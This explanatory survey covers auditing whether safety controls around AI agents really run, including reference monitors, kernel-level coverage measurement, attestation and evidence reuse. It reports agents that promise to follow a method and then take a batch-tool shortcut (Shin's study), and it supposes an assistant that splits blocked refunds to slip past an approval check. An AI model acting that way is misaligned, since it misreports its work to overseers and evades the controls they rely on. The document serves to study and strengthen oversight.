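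Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a preprint on checking companies' statements about their agents, borrows two terms from financial auditing. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the record contains every event. To test occurrence, an auditor looks for outside evidence of each log entry. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the outside evidence and looks for each event in the log. Zhao recommends both tests. In the shop, this could also reveal an approval with no matching request, which might mean that the tool failed or that the outside log has a gap.

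Zhao illustrates this with an invented case, modelled on a law firm, in which an agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before each such email is sent. An authorisation server records the approvals, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records the deliveries. For one email, the gateway recorded a delivery and the agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat window, but the server had no record of an approval. That email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete. For another email, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so the missing record did not show that the email broke the policy.

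### A check that is always invoked

Matching records finds missed actions after they have happened. In the early 1970s, computer-security researchers set the stricter goal of building systems in which no action could miss the check. Their mechanism, called a reference monitor, checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a resource, such as a file.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a preprint that applies the idea to AI agents, lists Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor. The system must always invoke it, the programs it governs must be unable to modify it, and it must be small and simple enough to verify. The shop's tool-call check fails the first criterion, however well it judges the calls that reach it.

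Complete mediation applies the first criterion to every action in the system, including actions taken during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also gives reason to doubt saved approvals, because the manager who gave one may since have lost the authority to approve refunds.

An instruction in the model's prompt to check the refund policy can't meet the first criterion, since nothing forces the model to follow it. A second model that reviews each action can run every time. However, *Ring-0 by Default* points out that such a monitor, though outside the agent, still reads the text of the action it is judging, so that text could influence its decision.

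### Missing checks in Linux

An early attempt to test whether a system always ran its checks examined the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and starts programs for other software. Developers were adding authorisation hooks, points where the kernel calls a security module that can allow or refuse an operation. They placed the hooks deep inside the kernel, close to the operations, which made it harder for a program to pass a check on one file and then swap in another. But it also left no single entry point to inspect, and a developer could easily overlook an operation that needed a hook.

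In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) modified a compiler to insert a logging call before each access to important kernel data, such as the data describing a file. A separate module logged each authorisation. They also recorded when each request to the kernel began and ended, which let them match accesses with authorisations from the same request.

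The researchers had no complete list of the authorisations each operation required. They assumed that most of the hooks were in the right place and looked for exceptions, such as an operation that had an authorisation in one part of the kernel but not in another. *Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework*, a later journal article by Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang, takes its title from this approach.

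One exception was in a function that changed which groups a running program belonged to. The current version had a hook, but an older version, which the kernel kept for compatibility, changed the same data without one. Most of the other old functions were safe because they converted their input and then called their current versions, which included the hooks. The standard library no longer used the unprotected function, so ordinary use of the system would probably never have revealed the fault, and the researchers had to write a special program to test it.

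Another exception depended on what counts as an opportunity. The kernel checked a program's permission at the start of every ordinary read, because the permission might have changed since the program opened the file. But a program could also map a file into its own memory and then read it without further checks. The Linux developers patched the other faults that Edwards and colleagues reported, but instead of adding a check for this one, they decided that nobody should map a file that needs a check on every read.

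An operation without its own authorisation isn't always a fault. While reading a file, the kernel also looked at the file's directory to decide whether to send a notification, and no hook covered that step. The researchers concluded that the permission to read the file was enough, because the kernel reached the step only after granting that permission. Someone who understands the system therefore has to review each mismatch.

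Looking for exceptions works only if the control runs in some places and not in others. It would have found the sub-agents' unchecked calls, because the main agent's calls did go through the check, but not the shop's missing output filter, because the filter ran on none of the 200 replies and there was no exception to find.

The method also covers only code that runs during the test. Edwards and colleagues used several workloads, including a vulnerability scanner and programs they wrote to follow up suspicious results, but one standard benchmark ran only about 20% of the kernel's code. They also logged just one in every 20 requests, because the disk couldn't keep up with a full log. They noticed no loss of relevant information, since the benchmarks repeated the same requests many times, but a request that occurred only once could easily have gone unrecorded.

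### Fifteen actions and a record from the kernel

In *guardscope*, a preprint about software of the same name, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) make a similar comparison for AI agents. They tested controls in several positions around a harness, the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls. They say nobody had previously used a record from the kernel to measure how many of an agent's actions such controls check.

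The test uses a fixed workload of 15 actions. Seven are tool calls, and eight are actions the software takes directly through the operating system. A script feeds them to a real harness without a language model, so every run contains the same 15 opportunities and there is no need to reconstruct the denominator from logs. However, the result applies only to actions somebody thought to include.

Before each measurement, the script sends an action that the control's policy must deny. The measurement starts only if the control refuses the action and a record of the refusal arrives. This serves as a positive control, testing that both the safety control and its log work. Without it, the researchers might start measuring before the safety control was working and wrongly conclude that its position had caused it to miss actions. The test matters in practice because ActPlane, the in-kernel control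 they tested, failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried.

During the run, the control records its decisions while a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. None of the components under test can select or modify the sensor. Each tool call carries an identifier, which the control copies into its decision record. Actions that never reach the control have no decision record, so *guardscope* recognises them in the sensor's record by their targets, which the researchers fix in advance.

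The software then compares the records and gives each action one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Checked and allowed | The control evaluated the action and let it proceed |
| Checked and denied | The control refused the action, and the kernel's record confirms that it did not happen |
| Bypassed | The action took effect without passing through the control |
| Prevented | Something other than the control's policy, such as a network block, stopped the action |
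| Indeterminate | The records do not establish any of the other outcomes |

A refusal in the control's log is therefore not enough for *guardscope* to classify an action as "checked and denied". If the kernel's record shows that the action happened anyway, *guardscope* reports that the denial did not stop it. This would expose some of the disconnected decisions described earlier.

If the kernel records a kind of event that the control should inspect, but the event has no matching decision, *guardscope* reports a finding instead of dismissing the event as noise. It can also run without the kernel sensor, but then it labels all its results as self-reported and unverified.

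### Equal coverage, different protection

Two of the tested designs checked the same number of actions. One combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway, a separate service that inspects tool requests before they reach the tools. The other used ActPlane in the kernel.

| Design | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness plus gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 15 (47%) |
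| Kernel control | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The two designs checked none of the same actions. The harness and gateway checked every tool call and nothing else, whereas ActPlane missed every tool call and checked all but one of the other actions. This difference could matter more to the shop than the percentage. If the assistant issues refunds only through tool calls, the kernel control might miss all of them, while the harness and gateway would give the shop a chance to apply its refund rules. An audit should therefore report coverage separately for each type of action.

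Together, the two designs would cover 7 + 7 = 14 of the 15 actions, or 93%. Toyoda and colleagues did not test this figure by running the combination, and two controls can interfere with each other, as Volvo and Uber feared theirs would.

Adding a second control does not always increase coverage. The harness's permission checks alone covered the same seven tool calls as the checks and the gateway together. The gateway added information about the requests, such as their full contents, but did not cover any more actions. The researchers also identified five types of action that no control outside the kernel would check, so combining those controls would not cover them either.

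Coverage alone also doesn't show how many actions a system prevents. In a third design, a gateway handled all the tool calls and a network block stopped two of the other actions. The results imply that 7 actions were checked, 2 were prevented and 6 bypassed the control. Coverage is still 7 of 15, but only 6 actions took effect unchecked, compared with 8 in each of the designs in the table. If an auditor left the prevented actions out of the denominator, coverage would rise to 7 of 13, or 54%, even though the control checked no more actions. Reporting the prevented actions separately is clearer.

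The one action that the harness, gateway and kernel control all missed was a network connection. The network block stopped both of the workload's direct network connections, so on paper, adding it to these three controls would leave none of the 15 actions both unchecked and able to take effect. Nobody has tested this combination either.

### The position of a control and its installed hooks

According to the researchers' analysis, a control in the kernel could in principle have checked every type of action in the workload. ActPlane checked only 7 of the 15 actions because it could inspect operations only where it had hooks, and it had none for the tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues say that the runs confirmed their predictions, but this is true of the kernel design only if the prediction is an upper limit. An auditor who relied on a diagram showing a control in the kernel would have greatly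 overestimated its coverage.

More hooks would not necessarily solve the shop's problem. A control in the kernel can detect that a program has opened a connection to the refund system, but it generally can't identify which tool call caused it or read what the request contains. It could block connections to an unfamiliar address, but it couldn't enforce a rule that applies only to refunds above £500. The harness and gateway can read the amount, but they miss actions outside the tool calls.

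The researchers also sorted several dozen existing products and configurations by where their controls sit. Gateways were the largest group, and most of the systems used designs with relatively narrow coverage. For most systems, the researchers relied on documentation instead of running them. The classification shows where developers tend to put controls, but not how many actions any one system would check.

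### How far the measurements apply

The workload's 15 actions came from only 4 of the 15 action types the researchers identified. The results for the other 11 types, including every case where coverage varies with a developer's setup, come from analysis of the designs. The researchers drew up the list of types with help from two AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete.

The 47% figures are also a poor guide to coverage in live traffic. Seven of the workload's 15 actions are tool calls. If 95% of an agent's real actions were tool calls, a control that checked every tool call and nothing else would have 95% coverage, and one that missed them all could have at most 5%. The researchers chose the mix of actions to test the controls' positions, not to represent how people use agents.

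Some results held when the researchers changed the setup. The simplest gateway design produced the same counts with two independently developed harnesses, and five of the eight designs produced the same counts on two types of processor. This suggests that those results came from where the controls sat rather than from a quirk of one harness or machine. The researchers ran the kernel control with only one harness, so they could not compare its counts across harnesses.

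The kernel's record has gaps too. It doesn't show tools whose effects stay entirely within the harness's memory, so an auditor who counted opportunities from this record alone would miss them. It also mixes the agent's activity with that of other programs on the same computer. In the test, the researchers could separate the two because they knew the actions' targets in advance. In a live system, the auditor would have to match the kernel's events with other records and report any that remain ambiguous as unknown. Zhao also notes that comparing records cannot rule out an action that appears in none of them.

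A control may check an action and still wrongly allow it. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it passes through the control, whether or not the policy is sensible or the decision is correct. ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. The denial shows that it could stop an action, but the researchers caution that one denial does not establish how well it enforces a policy.

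## Can the record be trusted, and does it hold for the next version?

Every count in an audit depends on a record, and some records are easier to falsify than others. The assistant's own account of what it checked is the weakest evidence. An auditor can rank the other kinds by who could have falsified them.

| Evidence | Example | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | The assistant writes that it checked the rules | The model, by writing something untrue |
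| The control's own log | The tool-call check logs an approval | A fault in the control, or its developers |
| The harness's log | The software that runs the agent logs each tool call | A fault in the harness, its operator, or an agent that can edit the log |
| An external observer's record | The refund system's ledger | A fault in the observer, or whoever runs it |
| A signed or hardware-attested record | A signed statement that a particular filter processed a reply | Whoever controls the signing key, or a fault in the hardware or the program |

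The order is only a rough guide. A digital signature shows which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed the record since. If the control's developers hold the key, they could sign a false record, so an unsigned ledger kept by an independent payments company may be better evidence.

Koch recommends deciding in advance what evidence each control must leave and who is accountable for it. In Koch's example, a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 should leave an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter.

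### What the agent promised and what it did

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how far agents' statements differ from their tool calls. In the main test, six models were supposed to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a batch tool that could process all the files at once. The compliance gap is the difference between how often the models agreed to follow the method and how often the tool-call log showed that they had.

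With the plainest prompt, none of the models followed the method in any of the 60 sessions, although they agreed to it at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions.

Compliance depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, compliance was 90–100% for four of the models, 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0% for GPT-4o. Shin summarises the plainest prompt as "check these files", so part of the original result may reflect a weak instruction. A single correction during the session also fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

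The full study covers 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%, which suggests that the models had been using it as a shortcut. But they complied only 4% of the time on a task that had no batch tool and required them to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. When the task was to record a reason for each decision, compliance was 97%. Shin's explanation is that training rewards helpful-looking text and not the steps behind it. The results fit this explanation, but none of these experiments changed how the large models were trained.

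Shin also asked nine raters to judge the sessions from the models' text alone. Their majority judgment correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the method. Language models did better on the same material, averaging 40–53% accuracy in preliminary results. Scoring from the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate.

Shin argues from information theory that no reader can recover behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. This is correct, but some shortcuts leave one. For example, Shin's benchmark plants errors in the files, and a model that really read the files should be able to report them. All six models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The study still gives an auditor good reason to count tool calls rather than rely on promises.

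### Evidence outside the agent's reach

An agent that knows an audit's rules could adapt its behaviour to them, so in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues hid the rules until each run had finished. Their 210 tasks were based on ordinary requests, such as processing a refund or reviewing an insurance claim. Each task's rules specified which tools each agent could call, which records it could open and what it could tell other agents. The agents saw only the goal, their role and their tools.

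During a run, the software logged tool calls and messages between agents. Most tasks also used a small database that the tool calls could change, and the auditors kept its final state. So they could compare what an agent said it had done with both the log and the database.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. The overall scores, which combined safety with task completion on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, but its results table shows 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenClaw harness. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82, but scored only 0.43 for respecting its boundaries. In all ten combinations, agents did worst at accessing only the records they were allowed to use.

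For each type of rule, a serious violation subtracts 0.30 from the safety score and a minor one subtracts 0.15. Four serious violations therefore reduce the score to zero whether the agent made ten calls or a thousand, so these scores are not coverage rates. An agent that takes more steps also has more chances to lose points.

The researchers say that all their evidence comes from channels the agents cannot manipulate. This is truer of the hidden rules than of the trace of tool calls, which the software rebuilds from session files that each harness writes. If a harness failed to record a sub-agent's call, the trace would omit it. The final database might still show an unrecorded change, but not that an agent had merely read a customer's record. An observer outside the harness, such as the kernel sensor in *guardscope*, can provide some of the missing evidence.

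### Should the record be separate?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues against relying on a separate observer, because a separate log can miss events or fall out of date when the system changes. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, prefers an architecture in which a program cannot act on the outside world directly. It has to submit a structured request to a single gate, which checks the request, carries it out and records the decision.

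McCann argues that this integrated record cannot diverge from execution because they are the same thing. This is reasonable for decisions made inside the gate. If the only way to release a refund also writes the record, nobody can forget to attach a logger to a new sub-agent. In only 50 runs, McCann measured almost no delay from the gate, with a median of 0.23 milliseconds through it and 0.24 without it.

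The record does not show whether a refund was paid. The gate may record that it released a £600 refund even though the refund system rejected the request or paid it twice. A faulty gate could also record the wrong amount, and the auditor would have nothing to compare it with. The record covers only actions that pass through the gate. McCann's companion paper contains computer-checked proofs that every action in the formal design passes through it, but an auditor still has to confirm that the installed system matches the design.

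McCann's record is a hash-linked chain. Each entry contains a digest, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This makes tampering easier to detect, but someone who controls the whole chain could also replace every later entry. To guard against this, the shop could regularly send the latest digest to an outside party.

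McCann acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding to work this way, and that the gate would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. The gate's record can show why the shop allowed a refund, but the auditor still needs to match it against the refund system's ledger.

### Proving to a customer that a guardrail ran

A customer usually can't inspect either record. Jin and colleagues built their proof-of-guardrail system for such outsiders, and it keeps the developer's agent private. Its five-step process relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from other software.

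1. The developer places an open-source guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, which handles the agent's inputs and outputs.
2. The hardware loads the wrapper and calculates a digest of its code.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper.
4. When the agent answers a message, the wrapper calculates a digest of the message and the response. The hardware platform then signs a statement containing this digest and the digest of the code.
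5. The user calculates the expected digests and compares them with the signed ones, then checks the signature against the platform's published key.

This procedure is called remote attestation. If everything matches, the user learns that this exact wrapper, including its guardrail, handled this message and produced this response. In tests, the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 to the response.

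The proof makes the agent slower and more expensive to run. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25–38% longer in the isolated environment. Creating each attestation took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent.

Attestation moves the user's trust to other parties. The user must trust the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services in this experiment, to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The experiment's content-safety guardrail also called an outside company's model over the internet, and the attestation covers the code that made the call but not the model. The wrapper can verify that it reached the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that service.

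The attestation also covers only one message and response. It does not show that every customer receives guarded replies, because the developer could run a second copy of the agent without the guardrail. In Zhao's terms, it is evidence of occurrence but not of completeness.

A response can be unsafe even if the guardrail really ran. The guardrail makes the ordinary errors described earlier, and Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and create harmful responses that it fails to catch. The digest covers the wrapper but not the private agent, which might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to avoid the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part to prompts and other material that cannot run as code. They also suggest that users ask for guardrails that the wider community has tested, since few users can judge a guardrail themselves.

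### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a run certificate for software that estimates what strangers could infer about a company or person from public documents. The software's owner runs it on an ordinary computer and receives a certificate listing the stages that ran and the results of the checks between them. One check compares the inputs and the software's fitted components with the digests declared at the start. Others confirm that no language model took part and that every answer either cites evidence or is labelled a guess. A monitor also records any network activity it observes.

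The software produces Al Ameen's certificate on the owner's computer. This is useful to owners who want to know what their copy did, but a stranger would have to trust the owner and the computer. Jin and colleagues' attestation is better suited to a stranger because the platform signs it with a key that the developer does not control. Al Ameen's certificate describes the analysis more fully, since it lists each stage and check.

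Individual answers have certificates too. The highest grade means applying the recorded rule to the recorded evidence reproduces the answer. In one test, the software had to find a fictional company's headcount. It found a sentence saying that salary letters were going to around 400 of the team and answered 400, but the correct figure was 450. The answer still received the highest grade because the rule produced 400 from that sentence.

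The certificate made the fault easier to find. Al Ameen traced the error to a rule that confused the size of a group with the size of the whole company. Restricting the rule to company-wide totals removed six certified errors from the original test data without losing any correct certified answers. Overall, 93% of the certified answers that the scoring software could judge were correct.

### When old evidence expires

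A trustworthy record may describe a version of the pipeline that no longer exists. Rerunning every check after every change is expensive, so teams often reuse old results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, a preprint, set out six conditions for reusing a signed record in a new release:

1. Someone authorised to certify that control signed the record.
2. The requirements for the control, including its declared dependencies, authorised signers and maximum evidence age, have not changed.
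3. The record is for the same deployment context, including the intended use and level of risk.
4. The record lists the declared dependencies, and the digest of each one matches the new release.
5. The record has not passed its maximum age.
6. The control passed.

A dependency is anything that can change the result, such as the control's code, its settings or the data it reads. Suppose the shop tested its approval check with a £600 refund, and the check held the refund. The shop now wants to release a new version of the assistant. The gate compares these digests, shortened here.

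| Dependency | At the test | In the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Approval check's code | a41f | a41f |
| Refund rules | 7c09 | 7c09 |
| Agent framework | 52be | e310 |

The check and the rules are the same, but the framework has changed, and a framework update can disconnect a check from the evidence it reads or the action it should stop. The old result therefore fails the fourth condition, and the shop has to repeat the £600 test before release. If the framework weren't on the list of dependencies, every digest on the list would match and the gate would accept the old result.

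Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that applies these conditions. A separate program, the planner, selects which checks to rerun, but the gate never reads those selections. The gate determines which checks are mandatory from the current policy and the release's risk level, then looks for a valid record of each. A fault in the planner can therefore cause unnecessary work or delay a release, but it can't make the gate overlook a missing check.

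The gate stopped eight of the nine manipulations or faults used to test it, including an edited result, a test signed by the team that built the model and evidence from a different deployment. A weaker gate that only verified signatures stopped three, and one that relied on the planner stopped one. None of the gates stopped the ninth, a release in which a fairness test's list of dependencies omitted a definition the test used. All nine tests assumed that the signing keys were secure and that authorised signers reported what they had measured.

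### Missing dependencies in 714 public pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public machine-learning pipelines to find out how often real projects omit a dependency. All the pipelines used Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a stage only when its definition or a declared dependency changes. The researchers treated each stage as a stand-in for a control and compared its declared dependencies with the code and settings it appeared to use.

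Reusing results avoided 83.4% of stage executions. But in 3.3% of the saved changes, the tool would have reused at least one result even though code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 218 of the pipelines (31%). In stages that evaluated a model, 4.9% of reused results were out of date, compared with 2.8% in training and 2.0% in data preparation. If changes to installed packages are also counted, the share of saved changes with an outdated result rises to 13.2%, although many package updates may have no effect.

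An outdated result can still be correct. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the result. That suggests an important mistake in about 1.2% of the saved changes. The sample includes many student and personal projects, so commercial pipelines may have a different rate.

In January 2024, developers corrected a script that the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses to evaluate its model for valuing homes for taxation. The script had capped estimated home values at 1 before calculating certain fairness statistics, when it should have set 1 as the minimum. The office had not declared the script as a dependency, so the tool would have kept the old statistics after the correction. The replay found outdated results in 83 of 264 saved changes before the office declared its scripts as dependencies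 in August 2024, and in none of the 141 afterward. The replay shows what the tool would have done, not that the office published the wrong statistics.

The researchers also tried to rerun affected stages before and after a change. Of the 40 cases they sampled, only three gave usable comparisons, and the result changed in one. In that case, somebody had added 13 items to an undeclared settings file, and the rerun produced a different table of training data. In another case, the stage no longer ran after the change. Most of the rest failed because of missing files, missing packages or other errors, and four gave different results even before the change. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often outdated evidence is wrong, but it does show how hard it can be to repeat an old check.

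Listing the code files that each stage imports as dependencies reduced outdated reuse from 3.3% to 0.4% of saved changes. The share of stages that had to run rose only slightly, from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning every stage whenever an unlisted file changed also reduced outdated reuse to 0.4%, but required 54.7% of stages to run.

The shop can also rerun a random sample of the checks that the gate would otherwise reuse. If it reruns 10% of them, a missing dependency that matters in ten releases still has a 35% chance of going undetected (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In the replay, sampling 10% and adding each missing dependency once it was found reduced outdated reuse by at most 22%. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest treating a discrepancy as a sign that the whole list may be incomplete, instead of adding only the dependency that caused it.

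### Testing the configuration that will run

Evidence can also expire when a pipeline moves from evaluation to live use, even if nobody changes its code, because the live system may have different settings, packages or tools. The deployment context in the record therefore has to match the live system's. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's tests, both weaker gates accepted evidence from a different deployment because they did not compare the contexts.

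The shop could have the pipeline record a digest of its active configuration each time it starts, in evaluation and in live use. The digest should cover the settings the program loaded, including defaults, along with the model version, package versions, prompts, available tools and attached controls. Matching digests would show that the recorded settings were the same. They wouldn't reveal whether an outside provider had changed a model without renaming it, so the auditor should also repeat a few positive controls in the live configuration.

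Some differences between the tested and released configurations are deliberate. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Testing without a control can show what the model does unaided, but not whether the control will run after release. Checking that requires another test with the control on, in the configuration users will receive.

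### Faults in the audit's own code

A signed and current record can still contain a wrong result if the audit's code is faulty. In the preprint *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of fault they found in their own software for testing whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The software changed the format or meaning of benchmark questions and recorded whether a model's score changed.

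Because of one fault, some of the changes never reached the model. The software stored a new style of answer label in a field that an older part of the program read, but a newer scoring program built its own prompts and ignored that field. On two benchmarks, every prompt the model received was identical with and without the change. When the researchers checked the older part instead, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts were unchanged. A reader could have concluded that the new format didn't affect the model, when the model had never received it.

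A second fault was in the code that extracted answers from the model's text. It could read only 44% of one model's answers on a benchmark and marked the rest as incorrect. The other faults were scoring a benchmark by the wrong method, calculating uncertainty without pairing each altered question with its original, and using a measure that gave fair models a low score because their answers correctly stayed the same.

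The researchers introduced a scoring error while fixing the prompt fault. The new scorer retrieved probabilities for only the model's most likely next words. When none of the possible answers was among them, the scorer treated all the answers as equally impossible, and the measured effect of every change became exactly zero. The researchers found the error only by inspecting the raw probabilities after rerunning the test.

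Li and colleagues now require six checks before treating a result as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could qualify, because two of the six checks were still proposals. The study covers only two small models and five benchmarks, and does not estimate how common such faults are in other audits.

An execution audit can fail in similar ways. If the code that compares expected and recorded events drops every event without an identifier, it may report full coverage and sign the result. The auditor can test this code with a made-up record containing a known number of skips. The list of dependencies should also include the audit's own code. If the counter is repaired, the old version's counts no longer apply, and the auditor has to repeat the positive controls before relying on new ones.

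## Does the control change the outcome?

A control has to run to affect a refund or a reply, but it can run without changing the outcome. Suppose the shop's approval check holds every refund above £500, and the refund system separately rejects those same refunds. The check runs and its decision takes effect, but no refund above £500 would have gone out without it.

Software testers have long studied a similar problem, in which a program runs faulty code but still gives the right answer. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) describes a way to estimate three probabilities for any section of a program: that the section runs (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection), and that the affected data changes the output (propagation).

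In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller explain how to estimate each one. For the first, the tester runs the program on random inputs and records how often it reaches the section. For the second, the tester makes a small change to the section's code and compares the data immediately afterwards. If 345 of 1,000 executions leave different data, the estimate is 0.345. For the third, the tester alters a value while the program runs and checks whether the output changes. Voas and Miller call an error "cancelled" if it disappears before it reaches the output.

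The model's later actions can also undo a control's decision. Suppose the shop's tool-call check runs 291 times and blocks 12 refunds. If the model then splits nine of those refunds into smaller ones that pass the check, only three of the blocks change how much money leaves the shop.

### Coverage and the faults that tests find

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is the closest equivalent to an execution count in software testing. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined how well coverage predicts whether tests find faults. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They made thousands of small changes to each program, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many of these "mutants" each set detected.

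Larger sets of tests tend to run more code and find more faults, so the researchers compared sets of the same size. The correlation between coverage and fault detection then fell to low or moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, one measure of the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal code that needs more tests, but that tests with high coverage are not necessarily good.

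Their study has limits. They assumed that any mutant the developers' full test suite missed was harmless, which excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants. Few of their random test sets had very high coverage, so they could have missed a relationship that appears only at that level.

Other studies found stronger relationships. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported that coverage correlated with fault detection across about 200 sets of tests from different projects. Kochhar and colleagues studied two large systems and found a moderate correlation in one and a strong correlation in the other, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026).

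*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited the question with about 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Coverage was fairly useful for comparing models, because those whose tests covered more branches also tended to detect more mutants, with a correlation of 0.82. But it was a poor guide for comparing test suites written by the same model. The number of tests made little difference, contrary to the 2014 result.

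Coverage also became unreliable when the code given to the models might already contain a bug, probably because a model can treat the bug as intended behaviour and write a test that expects it. An auditor could make the same mistake by running a control and recording whatever it does as the correct result.

### Counting only what the tests check

A test can run code without checking the result. *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) describes a test that ran 83% of a parser, a program that interprets structured text, but did not check what the parser returned. The test would have passed even if the parser had returned nonsense.

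Schuler and Zeller proposed counting only the code that contributes to a value the tests check. Their software starts at each check and traces backwards through the calculations and decisions that produced the value. By this measure, the parser test covered 0% of the code. Adding one check that the parser had returned something raised the figure to 65%.

Across seven projects, the tests ran 67% of the code on average, but only 43% contributed to a checked value. In one project, part of the gap arose because the software couldn't trace some of the connections. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the checks, the share of code contributing to a checked value fell by an average of 23%, while the share of mutants detected fell by 14%.

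Even code that contributes to a checked value may be wrong without any test failing. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) tested this in the preprint *Covered Is Not Checked*. Their software forces a yes-or-no decision in a program to go the other way and reruns the tests that reach it. Across 11 Java projects, 18% of the decision outcomes that the tests exercised could change without causing a test to fail, as could 19% of the outcomes that the backward-tracing method had classified as checked.

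The researchers examined 22 of the undetected changes. Detecting half of them would have required a new test input rather than a stricter check, and about a third didn't affect the program's results. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a control has no visible effect may need different test cases, better scoring, or neither if the control doesn't change the outcome.

### Deletion tests

Software testers have also removed the entire contents of functions to see whether any test fails. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) describes functions that the tests run but that a developer could empty without making any test fail.

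In a deletion test, the auditor disables a control in an isolated copy of the pipeline and reruns the evaluation. If every score stays the same, those scores are no evidence that the control works. The copy should use a stand-in for the refund system so that no real money goes out.

Replacing the control with a function that allows everything is usually better than removing it. If the check were missing, a fail-closed pipeline would stop, and the scores would change because the assistant could no longer do anything rather than because harmful refunds got through. The auditor should also run a positive control to confirm that the safety control is disabled. For example, if the approval check is disabled and no other limit applies, a £600 refund should reach the stand-in without waiting for a manager.

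If the scores don't change, the execution records from the ordinary run can help explain why.

| Records with the control on | Possible reason the scores stayed the same | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The control never ran | It is disconnected, or no case reached it | Run a positive control |
| It ran but never intervened | No case needed it, or it missed the ones that did | Add cases with known answers |
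| It intervened, but the outcomes were the same | Another control or the model also prevented the harm | Disable the other control too |
| It intervened and the outcomes changed | The evaluation does not score the result that changed | Correct the scoring |

The third row describes the approval check and the refund system's own limit. Disabling only one of them would not change the outcome, because the other would still stop a large refund. The auditor would have to disable both to see one go out. Both controls are still useful, since each protects the shop if the other fails.

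### A switch for every component

Deletion tests are much easier if developers have provided a way to turn off one control without disturbing the others. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Xcientist, a system in which AI agents propose research ideas, write the code and run the experiments. The code must allow each component of an idea to be disabled or replaced while the rest stays the same, and it must document what changes.

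Xcientist then plans one test for each component. If a test is missing or invalid, the system cannot mark the study as fully validated. The researchers stress that a switch only makes a comparison possible, and somebody still has to run the experiment under matching conditions.

One study tried to improve traffic forecasts by adding corrections to an existing model, using a filter meant to remove information the model already had. Disabling the filter changed the average error by only 0.0019 (the final model's error was about 1.56), so a later design replaced it. This was a data filter, not a safety control, but a developer could use the same test, or interventions like those in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, to find a safety filter that contributes little.

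In another study, a new memory system for AI agents raised an answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391. The researchers had no tests of some components, so they couldn't tell which changes had produced the improvement. The shop would have the same problem if it added three filters in one release and then saw fewer harmful refunds.

### The same cases with the control on and off

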